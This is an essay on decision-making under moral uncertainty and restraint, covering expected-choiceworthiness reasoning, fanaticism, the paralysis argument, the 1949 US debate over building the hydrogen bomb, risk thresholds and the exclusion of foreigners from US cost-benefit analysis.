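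In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argues that philosophers have been too quick to draw practical conclusions from moral risk. One reason is that moral issues interact. His later book with Bykvist and Ord gives the example of Harry, who thinks animals probably don't matter but worries that eating them may be gravely wrong. If this were the only moral question about his dinner, he should choose the vegetarian dish. But when people buy beef or lamb, farmers raise more animals, some of which seem to have fairly good lives. On some views it is good to bring such lives into existence, so avoiding the meat might be wrong.

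Harry may also have a strong duty to help the poor. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that saving a life costs about $3,200, roughly what an extra $1.53 a week on food would add up to over forty years. Perhaps he should eat whatever is cheapest and donate the savings. MacAskill and colleagues argue that Harry still has to decide how plausible each view is, not that he should eat meat. They think the original argument is basically right about factory-farmed chickens, whose lives are probably bad.

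The authority's doubts also favour different options. Some plausible moral views give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone badly off than when it goes to someone well off, and almost none give it less. Doubt about this question therefore favours patients with grave diseases, and so an early launch. Doubt about whether to count future people favours whichever option best protects them, which may be to wait. An institution that considered only the possible violation of rights would hold back more often than its own moral beliefs warrant.

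MacAskill's other reason is that the size of a possible wrong depends on how one compares the theories. Suppose Harry is unsure whether an animal's welfare counts as much as a human's or only one ten-thousandth as much. On the book's simplified figures, MEC rules out the chicken if his credence in equality is at least about 0.9 per cent, assuming equality would mean that animals matter far more than he had thought. If it would instead mean that humans matter far less, the threshold is about 98.9 per cent.

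The authority faces the same ambiguity over killing and letting die. Suppose that launching now would kill one million people on average, and that waiting would let five million die. The book's figure for ordinary morality is that killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die. The scores below are in millions, with one death that the authority merely allows counting as −1 on ordinary morality:

| | Ordinary morality | Equally bad, because letting die is worse than people think | Equally bad, because killing is less bad than people think |
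|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1 |
| Wait | −5 | −5,000 | −5 |

If the authority divides its credence evenly between ordinary morality and the middle column, launching averages −1,000 and waiting −2,502.5, so MEC selects launching. If it divides its credence evenly between ordinary morality and the right-hand column, launching averages −500.5 and waiting −5, so MEC selects waiting. In both cases the authority is unsure whether killing is worse than letting die. Which option this doubt favours depends on which column is set against ordinary morality, a question the authority may never have considered.

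### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

A reasonable authority might give some credence to both of these ways of making killing and letting die equal. The column with the larger numbers would then tend to decide the result, even if the authority found it much less plausible. In the extreme case, which philosophers call fanaticism, a view the authority barely believes determines the choice because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

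MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which he should obviously lie, but has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on the absolutist view, then 1 per cent of that wrong is still infinite, and MEC implies that Doug should let ten people die.

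Fanaticism can favour action as well as extreme caution. Suppose we add an absolute ban on risking innocent lives to the authority's original scores. Under the ban, launching scores −1,000,000, waiting scores −500,000 because it may end in a launch, and never launching scores 0. An absolute duty of rescue reverses these scores, with 0 for launching, −500,000 for waiting and −1,000,000 for never launching. The authority reduces its other credences slightly to make room.

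| Views added, with credence | Launch | Wait | Never | MEC selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 56.5 | 15 | Wait |
| Ban, 0.001 | −975 | −444 | 15 | Never |
| Rescue, 0.001 | 25 | −444 | −985 | Launch |
| Ban, 0.001, and rescue, 0.001 | −975 | −944 | −985 | Wait |
| Ban, 0.001, and rescue, 0.0011 | −975 | −994 | −1,085 | Launch |

In the last two rows, changing the credence by one ten-thousandth changes the decision from waiting to launching, and nobody can measure moral beliefs that precisely. If the stakes were infinite, the expected score of all three options would be either infinitely bad or undefined, so MEC could not rank them.

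Views that aren't absolutist can also produce enormous numbers. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) cites Bostrom's estimate, based on the possible size of the future population, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This could support a long delay if delay makes the launch safer, or an early launch if the technology would protect humanity from some other disaster.

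Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the result or giving fanatical views no more than an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both options. They argue that accepting the result doesn't help if the scores have no definite sum, and that no evidence could ever persuade someone who gives absolutism zero credence, even if every thoughtful person came to accept it after long reflection.

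The standard remedy is a cap on how much can be at stake. MacAskill and colleagues think a cap has severe problems too, because the right choice then depends oddly on facts about the past and becomes bizarre when the total is close to the cap. They observe that the difficulty the cap is meant to fix also arises from uncertainty about facts, since one cannot rule out an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They expect any solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty as well. That is a fair defence of MEC against its rivals, but the authority still has no way to decide.

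They also suggest treating absolutist views as bare rankings and using the Borda count. An absolute ban with a credence of 0.001 could then add at most 0.002 points to any option, too little to affect the authority's choice. The drawback, as before, is that this ignores any real difference in stakes.

Their last remedy is to change the comparison, so that Doug supposes a lie is equally bad under absolutism and utilitarianism. Absolutism then makes saving lives almost worthless instead of making lying infinitely bad. If Doug gives this comparison even one ninety-ninth as much credence as he gives absolutism, he should lie according to MEC. This is the right answer, but it still depends on a view he hardly believes, since his credence in it is about one in ten thousand. An institution can at least test for this by removing each improbable view in turn and checking whether its choice changes.

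### The paralysis argument

Strict limits on causing harm create a problem even for someone who is sure of them. Most people who accept such limits think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons to provide a benefit of the same size. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these two beliefs, combined with ordinary facts about cause and effect, imply that people should do as little as possible.

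Their example is driving to a supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a tiny delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who will affect others in turn. Over the centuries, the drive will lead to some fatal accidents and prevent others. The driver has no reason to expect more of one than of the other.

Suppose driving to buy groceries leads to n deaths and prevents n deaths, and that doing harm counts twice as much as either allowing harm or conferring a benefit. Driving then scores −2n + n = −n. If the driver stays at home, just as many people may live and die in unforeseen ways, but the driver only allows this, so staying at home scores −n + n = 0. Because n grows over time, the difference soon outweighs any reason for buying groceries.

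MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday actions to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gains a dollar, and a stranger either dies or is saved, with about equal chances. Someone who believes in constraints would refuse to roll, yet seems to take a similar gamble with every trip to the shops.

Waiting doesn't solve the authority's problem, because a ten-year research programme has the same kind of unforeseeable effects. If any chance of causing harm ruled out an option, both the launch and the programme would be impermissible. MacAskill and Mogensen present this result as absurd and as a reason to revise some of the beliefs that led to it.

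One reply is that people need not consider effects they cannot foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects would have to be set at some level of probability, and no single level is plausible. A chance of killing one person might be small enough to ignore when the same chance of killing a million is not. Another reply is that the driver isn't responsible for harms that result from other people's free choices. But most people think it wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even though it is the dictator who decides to use them.

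*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, discusses the philosopher David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might apply only to harm that people intend, or use as a means to their ends. Shoppers do not intend distant car crashes, so they may go on shopping. But many people also want to forbid some unintended harms, such as running over one person on the way to rescue five. The suggestion would also weaken the rights-based case against launching, because the authority doesn't intend a disaster either. The authority would still have to weigh the possible deaths against the benefits, but the deaths would have no special weight.

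Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes more promisingly that if an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Nobody can say that a given stranger is more likely to die because someone went shopping, so the constraint does not apply to shopping. A launch does raise the risk to healthy people, so they keep their special claim against it. But it may lower the risk to someone who is already dying, who would then have no such claim.

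MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar idea and rejected it because of a case about an ambulance. In this case, a town could buy a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone in the town would be safer on balance, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think using it would still be wrong. A defender of constraints could reasonably give up this verdict, because it is less certain than the verdict that people may go shopping.

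Their solution is to allow acts whose expected benefits to the long-term future outweigh the harms. This permits very little besides working for posterity. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even this would fail, because anyone who makes a long human future more likely also helps bring about all the harm that people will do in it. The essay also questions how strong the preference for avoiding harm is. Having a child leads to countless harms and benefits, yet most believers in constraints don't think it wrong, so they must already accept that benefits can make up for a good deal of harm.

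### Does moral doubt matter at all?

Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, rejects the assumption made so far that a decision-maker's moral doubts affect what they ought to do. She thinks people should do what morality actually requires, whatever they believe about it. Her opening example is someone who is 90 per cent sure that an act is required, though failing to do it would be only a minor wrong, and 10 per cent sure that the act is deeply wrong. It seems natural that this person should hold back, but on Harman's view they should do so only if morality actually requires it.

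She argues that if people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then those who do so are blameless, even when their beliefs are terrible. An official might sincerely believe that the inhabitants of a distant island do not matter, and approve a weapons test that poisons them. That belief would not excuse the official, though being misinformed that the island was empty might. A theory on which this official ought to approve the test therefore seems badly wrong.

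Brian Weatherson, another sceptic, objects to the motive behind hedging, or adjusting one's choice to allow for the chance that another moral view is right. He argues that good people care about their friends, their patients and strangers in danger, whereas someone who hedges seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, which he regards as a kind of fetishism. Brian Hedden has also argued that what people ought to do depends on their uncertainty about the facts but not on their uncertainty about morality. He doubts, among other things, that anyone can compare the scores that rival theories give to options, as hedging requires.

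If the sceptics are right, the moral-risk argument fails, but that alone does not make it permissible for the authority to launch. If launching violates people's rights, the authority should refrain even if it is 99 per cent sure that launching is permissible. It should launch if delay is the greater wrong, and its moral doubts give it no reason to wait. Uncertainty about the chance of disaster would still count, because it concerns the facts.

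Sepielli (2017) answers Harman in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*. He bases the relevant "ought" on how probable moral views are given a person's evidence, which can differ greatly from how confident the person is in them. The official has ample evidence that the islanders matter, so a sincere belief that they do not is no defence. On Sepielli's account, hedging is a person's best attempt at doing what there is most reason to do. That attempt may not be the best option, as with Jill's choice of drug A.

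Tarsney defends hedging by arguing that, to be rational, people's choices should fit their beliefs about how strong the reasons for each option are. Someone who sees a real chance that an act is monstrous and does it anyway for a trivial gain fails to act on their own view of the reasons. This argument is compatible with Harman's claim that the person's beliefs may themselves deserve blame. As for Weatherson's charge, people can hedge out of concern for others. An official who is unsure whether animals or future generations have moral claims may hesitate because of what might happen to them, without thinking about keeping a clean record.

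The most practical argument for hedging is that people in doubt need some way to decide. Barry and Tomlin agree that Jane should do the right thing, but she doesn't know what that is. Suspending judgement doesn't help, because whatever she does, she will be treating one answer as good enough to act on. The authority is in the same position, since doing nothing for ten years is also a choice. This shows that a rule about moral doubt would be useful, but it doesn't prove that such a rule is true. A sceptic can reply that morality need not give usable instructions to everyone who wants them.

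Sepielli's defence also raises the question of what evidence would make 30 per cent, rather than 10 or 50, the correct credence in a rights-based view. This is much less clear than in a laboratory, where researchers can count failed tests. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli treats the use of such intermediate probabilities as one of the most serious worries about the approach, along with the problem of comparing theories.

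A third worry is that an authority can also doubt the rules for handling moral doubt. If it is unsure whether to use MEC or the Borda count, it seems to need a further rule for weighing the two, and it might be unsure about that rule as well. Sceptics see this regress as a reason never to start hedging. Tarsney responds that some requirements of rationality apply to people whether or not they believe in them, just as Harman thinks moral requirements do. Both sides then accept that some standard applies to people who doubt it, but disagree about whether that standard takes account of their other moral doubts.

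## Is restraint a moral reason in itself, or only a forecast of harm?

A government may reject a weapon because it expects the weapon to do more harm than good. Better information could then change its mind. It may instead believe that some things should not be done to people even for a better result, and a favourable forecast would not be enough to persuade it. In October 1949 eight American scientists and engineers gave their government both kinds of reason not to build the hydrogen bomb.

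The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb that August. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted an effort to develop it on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb project. The Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it.

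The Commission asked whether it should begin an "all-out" effort at once. It also asked whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989).

In its reply, the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that no member was willing to endorse a high-priority programme. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. The committee thought that only a full test could show whether a design worked, but it gave a concerted effort "a better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition problem was solved, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as desired. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles,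 and the committee saw no way to use such a weapon only against military targets.

The advisers were exercising restraint, since they advised against the bomb even though they thought it would probably work. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they recommended studying ways to produce more fissionable material, doing more work on battlefield atomic bombs, and testing a fission bomb boosted by a little fusion fuel.

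### Danger and principle

The eight agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment", but gave their reasons in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed the majority annex, which concluded that nobody should ever produce a Super. They argued mainly that the dangers to humanity "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They thought the Super might become a weapon of genocide, its fallout might have global effects, and owning it would turn world opinion against the United States. If the Soviet Union built one and used it, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. The United States could also set an example by holding back, which might limit the scale of war.

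The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote the minority annex. They too mentioned fallout, lasting hatreds and the country's reputation, but their central claim was that no ethical view that gives a human being "a certain individuality and dignity", even one living in an enemy country, could justify using such a bomb. They wanted the president to announce that starting the programme was wrong on ethical principle, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who cheated.

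Oddly, the annex that relied mostly on consequences called for an unconditional commitment, while the one that relied on principle made American restraint depend on the Soviet response. Galison and Bernstein criticise both annexes. Fermi and Rabi implied that America would need the bomb if the Soviet Union built it, but did not explain why. None of the eight explained why the committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and turned against it only when others demanded speed.

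Some members had changed their minds within days. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi still thought that the country had to explore it, and Rabi expected the work to go ahead whatever they advised. Conant, who opposed the bomb on moral grounds from the start, seems to have persuaded the others. When Oliver Buckley, the head of Bell Laboratories, said he saw no moral difference between a given amount of destruction and a multiple of it, Conant answered that there were grades of morality.

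### The case for building it

In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States should be as well armed as any possible enemy. He gave the weapon a better than 50–50 chance of working, about the same odds as the committee gave. He thought the Soviet Union could probably build it too, and might already be well advanced. He considered a "government of atheists" unlikely to give it up for moral reasons, so an American renunciation could easily leave Stalin as its only owner. Strauss accepted that the bomb was horrible, but held that the danger lay in how people behaved, not in the physics. He also pointed out that some of the committee's members had recommended work on thermonuclear reactions in 1945.

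The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession of the bomb "intolerable". They valued it as a possible deterrent and a more flexible means of attack, and judged that these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. In January 1950 they added a moral argument, which Galison and Bernstein quote, that war itself was immoral and the blame belonged to whichever nation started it.

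Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, made the most forceful attack on the advisers. In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, he wrote that there was no "moral dividing line" between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He argued that 143 fission bombs would burn the same area as one Super, 1,000 square miles. He also accused the Super's opponents of inconsistency for calling it uniquely destructive while claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could do its military work.

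Lee DuBridge, one of the six who signed the majority annex, answered both points. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys about a hundred times the area, and very few targets were that big. Thirty atomic bombs could probably destroy any realistic target. A weapon can therefore be far worse for civilians without being much more useful to an army. DuBridge also argued that if the country's moral position was already bad, that was a reason to improve it. He did not insist that atomic bombs were moral and the Super immoral.

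One part of the majority's case soon weakened. The possible fallout from a few bombs had alarmed the six members of the majority, and the Commission had passed on the fear that about ten might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Later in November, Strauss reported that new studies put the number at many hundreds. An argument based on danger has to give way when the estimate of danger falls, but Fermi and Rabi's claim about the inhabitants of a bombed city did not depend on that number.

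### Truman's decision

The Commission divided three to two against developing the bomb. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, argued in a memorandum, *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* (1949), that the bomb would add nothing to the country's strength and would damage its policy of seeking peace. Another commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, noted that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The two in favour, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first and to proceed if that failed.

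For a time Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, supported a middle course. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949) record that on 3 November he suggested a moratorium of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". The government would use the time to seek an agreement, and would build the bomb if none was in sight. But Acheson came to doubt that anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example, and by January he supported going ahead.

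Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, to advise him. They met with him on 31 January 1950, and he approved their recommendation in seven minutes. According to an account that probably came from Acheson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice.

Truman (1950) publicly announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. His private order was to find out whether the weapon was feasible (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). Acheson had wanted to state explicitly that a decision on production would come later, but he dropped the passage when Johnson objected. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. Polls found that 73 per cent of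 Americans supported the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, though about half would have preferred to try for an agreement with Moscow first.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back too?

The majority hoped that an American example would influence others. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, examined this hope in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for it, and that nothing in the record suggests Soviet hesitation. A Soviet group under the physicist Igor Tamm had been working on a hydrogen bomb since June 1948.

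The United States might still have been safe if it alone had held back. The physicist Herbert York tested this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) by comparing what happened with two hypothetical histories in which only the Soviet Union went ahead. In reality, the United States exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true superbomb in November 1955.

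In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet programme would have kept to the same dates without an American test. The Soviet explosion of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme, which would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to turn a prototype into an arsenal. In the case York thought most likely, the first Soviet superbomb would have come only in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would not have learned from the American test that a better design existed. That is conjecture, but the test did get Soviet leaders' attention. A month after the test, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists to make every effort to finish the bomb they were working on.

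York thought the chance that restraint would have prevented these weapons altogether was much less than even, but worth a small risk. Bundy found York's technical argument persuasive but politically unrealistic, since no president could have refused to build the hydrogen bomb and then watched the Soviet Union test one without suffering severe political damage. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but regretted that nobody had developed Fermi and Rabi's pledge into a ban on thermonuclear tests, which neither side could have broken unnoticed. McMahon had doubted that violations would be detected, because he had been told that distant instruments would not pick up the fusion fuel, but the Commission believed it could detect a first Soviet test. Once either country had tested a hydrogen bomb, it would be too late to prevent the weapon this way.

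The majority therefore probably expected too much from setting an example, though it was probably right that the country could do so without undue risk. No one asked Stalin to accept a joint ban, so it is unknown whether he would have agreed.

### From a constraint on killing to a constraint on building

If these forecasts were all that mattered, York's dates could nearly settle the argument. But a moral constraint against killing would also matter, because it gives a stronger reason not to kill than to prevent other killings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty. Someone who accepts this constraint may think the United States must not burn a city even to stop the Soviet Union from burning two.

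So restraint is not a moral reason in itself. A state that declines to distribute a safe vaccine is exercising restraint, but it deserves no credit for doing so. The claim of the people in Moscow not to be killed may count independently of the overall result, and restraint matters when it respects that claim.

But this is a claim against using the bomb, and the question in 1949 was whether to develop it. Fermi remarked that exploring the weapon would not settle whether to use it. The officials who advised Truman asked whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the later decisions, a question quoted in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy paper that followed.

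One way to argue from the wrongness of using a weapon to the wrongness of developing it is to claim that it has no permissible use, so nobody could have a good reason to own it. Fermi and Rabi came close to this when they wrote that the hydrogen bomb's effects could not be confined to a military target. Strauss and McMahon answered with a list of military targets, including fleets, massed troops and invasion forces. The General Advisory Committee replied that any hydrogen bomb small enough for such targets would have no economic advantage over fission bombs. The argument from principle therefore relied on a factual claim about targets. Someone who wants the bomb purely as a deterrent may also object that its purpose is never to be used.

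The other argument is that building the bomb makes a forbidden use more likely. This turns the constraint into a limit on risk, which raises its own problems.

### When a constraint gives way

Kant thought some constraints were absolute, and so did Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1956 opposed an honorary Oxford degree for Truman because of Hiroshima. Threshold deontology is the more moderate view that a constraint holds until respecting it would have bad enough consequences. For example, it might be wrong to kill one innocent person to save ten, but permissible to do so to save a thousand.

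In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended a similar view for nations. He thought the rule against attacking civilians might be overridden in a "supreme emergency", when catastrophic defeat is close, and that Britain may have faced one when it began bombing German cities. A threshold view also makes Fermi and Rabi more consistent than they look. They could hold that the programme was wrong while there was hope of joint renunciation, but that a Soviet refusal might change that judgement. McMahon, who thought failing to build the bomb would almost guarantee disaster, could accept the constraint and say that the country had already reached the threshold for overriding it.

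One objection is that any threshold seems arbitrary. If the threshold is a thousand lives, killing one person is forbidden when it saves 999 others but permitted when it saves 1,000. A defender can reply that the boundary is vague, like the one between a hill and a mountain, and that there are still clear cases on either side. This reply seems reasonable in theory, but in practice the people who judge whether a threshold has been reached often want to cross it.

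### The two skiers

A threshold for how much good must be at stake does not settle how much risk of violating a constraint is too much. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith devised a case to show how hard it is to set that limit. Two skiers are coming down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes that he may kill deliberate attackers but must never kill someone who endangers others by accident. He is 95 per cent sure that each skier is an attacker, and the two cases are independent. Under his theory, that is confident enough to shoot.

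He may therefore shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second. But the probability that both are attackers is

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

The chance of shooting both skiers without killing an innocent person is only 90.25 per cent, below the required 95. So the theory allows the marksman to shoot either skier but not both. If there were fourteen skiers and the marksman shot them all, he would more likely than not kill at least one innocent person.

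The same thing happens with a dangerous arsenal. Suppose that each year of keeping it carries an independent 2 per cent chance of an attack on a city. If a government set a 5 per cent limit on each year's risk, the arsenal would always fall within it, even though the chance of at least one attack over fifty years would be about 64 per cent.

A defender of the limit could insist on judging each shot separately. But suppose the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a 9.75 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the theory forbids it. The theory would then permit him to kill both men with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

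Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch suggest applying the limit to each potential victim. Neither skier faces more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both, however many bullets he uses. This works well for the skiers, but the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person, as when a state keeps an arsenal year after year. Michael Huemer adds that the rule favours spreading risk across many people. Under a 5 per cent limit, a state could expose a million people to a 4 per cent chance of death each, with 40,000 expected to die, but could not expose one person to a 6 per cent chance.

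Another approach drops the limit and weighs the risk of a wrong against the good the act would do. If wrongly killing someone is as bad as letting 1,000 people die, a 5 per cent chance of it counts as 50 deaths, so the marksman may not shoot to save ten people. At a 0.5 per cent chance it counts as five, and the marksman may shoot. Doubling both the risk and the good doesn't change which is greater, so the answer is always the same for two skiers as for one. But the constraint is then no longer absolute, because saving enough lives would justify an act that was certain to kill someone wrongly.

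Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach show how an absolutist could weigh risks too. The value of saving lives rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling, say 100 points, while killing an innocent person costs 1,000. No number of lives could then justify a certain killing, but a large enough number could justify a risk of just under 10 per cent. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 60 points on this scale and saving twenty is worth 84:

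| | Shoot one skier | Shoot both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lives saved | 60 | 84 |
| Expected cost of wrongful killing | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 |
| Balance | +10 | −16 |

The marksman may shoot one skier but not both, whether he would use one bullet or two. This removes the contradiction, but he must now let the second ten people die because he has already saved ten others. Caps on moral stakes cause similar problems in cases of fanaticism, as discussed earlier.

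Some philosophers, among them Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum, doubt that any weighing of this kind can explain what is wrong with imposing risk. A person who recklessly endangers someone but happens to do no harm may still have wronged them. If so, the wrong depends on the risk the person took, and a method that scores only outcomes will leave it out. The hydrogen bomb is a fairly good example, since none has destroyed a city, yet people may still reasonably object to having lived as targets. But this objection does not establish how much risk is too much, which a government needs to know.

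### Restraint as a rule for fallible institutions

Consequentialists can defend firm restraint without accepting any constraint of this kind. They distinguish what makes an act right from the best way to decide what to do. Because an institution's calculations are unreliable and tend to favour what it already wants, it might get worse results by judging every grave step on its expected results than by refusing certain steps outright. Barrett and Schmidt argue for a flat ban on torture in this way.

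Suppose an institution considers 1,000 drastic proposals, of which 50 are justified. It recognises 90 per cent of the justified ones, but also wrongly judges 20 per cent of the others to be justified. It therefore approves 45 good proposals and 190 bad ones. If a bad approval does as much harm as a good one does good, the institution would do much better to refuse every proposal, even though it judges about four in five correctly.

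The record of 1949 gives some reason to worry about such errors. Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's chief link to the Commission, favoured the bomb but admitted in November that military analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it or what it would add to existing weapons. He observed, however, that people always found new ideas for using a weapon once it existed. A week later, the Chiefs concluded that the military benefits decisively outweighed the moral objections. The opponents' reasoning was also open to question, since Conant also wanted a larger conventional army and feared that the Super would distract from it.

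On this account, restraint rests on a forecast about the institution's own errors as well as about the technology. The forecast is only as good as the evidence of those errors. If the institution approved 2 per cent of the bad proposals instead of 20, it would approve 19 bad proposals and 45 good ones, and the ban would do more harm than good. The decision whether to build a hydrogen bomb also comes up only once, so there is no track record for it. One has to treat the bomb as part of a larger class, such as weapons whose main effect is to kill civilians, and people will disagree about which class to use.

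The older objection, which J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship", is that it makes no sense to obey a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The best reply is that the rule is meant partly to guard against the institution's feeling of clarity. This reply works while the institution might be mistaken, but when the exception really is clear, it gives no reason to keep the rule, though someone who believes in constraints would still have one.

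### Clean hands

People who refuse on principle are often accused of avoiding guilt themselves while leaving others to suffer the consequences. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber contrasted an ethic of conviction, in which a person does what is right and leaves the outcome to God, with an ethic of responsibility, in which a person must answer for the foreseeable results. He thought a politician who controls the use of force cannot live by conviction alone. McMahon similarly wrote that the bomb's opponents were so horrified that they had lost touch with reality, and that the first duty was to do what was necessary to win.

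The charge does not fit the advisers very well. In both annexes, they considered the possibility that the Soviet Union would build the bomb anyway, and concluded that the atomic stockpile was enough to retaliate with. They may have been wrong, though York's reconstruction suggests they were not. Either way, they were taking responsibility for the consequences. The charge would apply to someone who expected refusal to leave the country defenceless and still refused.

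Bernard Williams defended a kind of refusal that does not depend on such reassurance. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he declines, a more zealous man will take the job and push the research further, so a utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thought this advice treats George as a mere channel for producing good results and ignores his integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the commitments that shape their life.

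The physicist Hans Bethe was in a comparable position in 1949, when Edward Teller, the Super's leading advocate, urged him to join the project. Bethe declined after he and a colleague, Victor Weisskopf, agreed that even a victory with hydrogen bombs would not leave a world they wanted to preserve. Williams's argument supports Bethe's right to refuse even if someone else took his place. It helps much less with the choices of a president or a commission, whose decisions commit millions of people who do not share their convictions. An official who cannot in conscience carry out a policy can resign, as some of the committee considered doing after Truman's announcement, but the government still needs a policy.

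Walzer's essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) deals with people who stay in office. In its example, a newly elected leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order but has still done something wrong, and that a good leader would feel guilty. Critics find this incoherent because a leader who made the best choice has nothing to feel guilty about. But Walzer's view matches how people think about the victim. The tortured man has a complaint even if the torture saved hundreds, and someone who considered only the total harm could not explain why.

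If Walzer is right, a government that overrides a constraint still owes something to the people it wrongs or endangers. It should at least admit what it is doing and keep looking for a way to stop. Truman promised that the work would last only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. But he also ordered that no further official information about the bomb be released without his approval. Lilienthal found the meeting where he told the advisers they could not discuss it publicly "like a funeral party".

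## Who is left out of the decision model, and what are they owed?

Government analyses of a powerful technology leave out many of the people it would affect, often without anyone having decided that they don't matter. Some live abroad and have no standing in the analysis. Others will live so far in the future that discounting shrinks their losses to almost nothing. Analyses sometimes also omit harms that nobody has measured, or harms to animals and AI systems, because people disagree about whether such beings have interests at all.

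### Circular A-4

American regulation shows how people lose standing. US federal agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of a major regulation before issuing it. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the guidance on these estimates from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately.

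Suppose a regulation would cost Americans $2 billion, spare Americans $1.5 billion of harm, and spare people in other countries $9 billion. It has a net cost of $0.5 billion if only effects on Americans are counted, but a net benefit of $8.5 billion if effects on everyone are. Climate policy depended on this kind of choice. During Donald Trump's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted only damage within the United States and valued the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide at about $7. In 2021, the Biden administration returned to a global figure, about $51 at the same discount rate.

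OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) loosened the rule but still called for the main analysis to focus on citizens and residents "in many circumstances." This was more cautious than the global point of view that *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes it as recommending. An agency could include foreigners abroad if harm to them was a useful proxy for effects on Americans or on national interests, if counting it might persuade other countries to regulate too, or if legal obligations supported a global count. Most of these grounds depend on American interests, and it is odd to count a flooded Bangladeshi farmer's losses because doing so is useful to Americans.

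Under the 2023 version, an agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count their compliance costs too, so it could not include effects on foreigners only when they helped its case.

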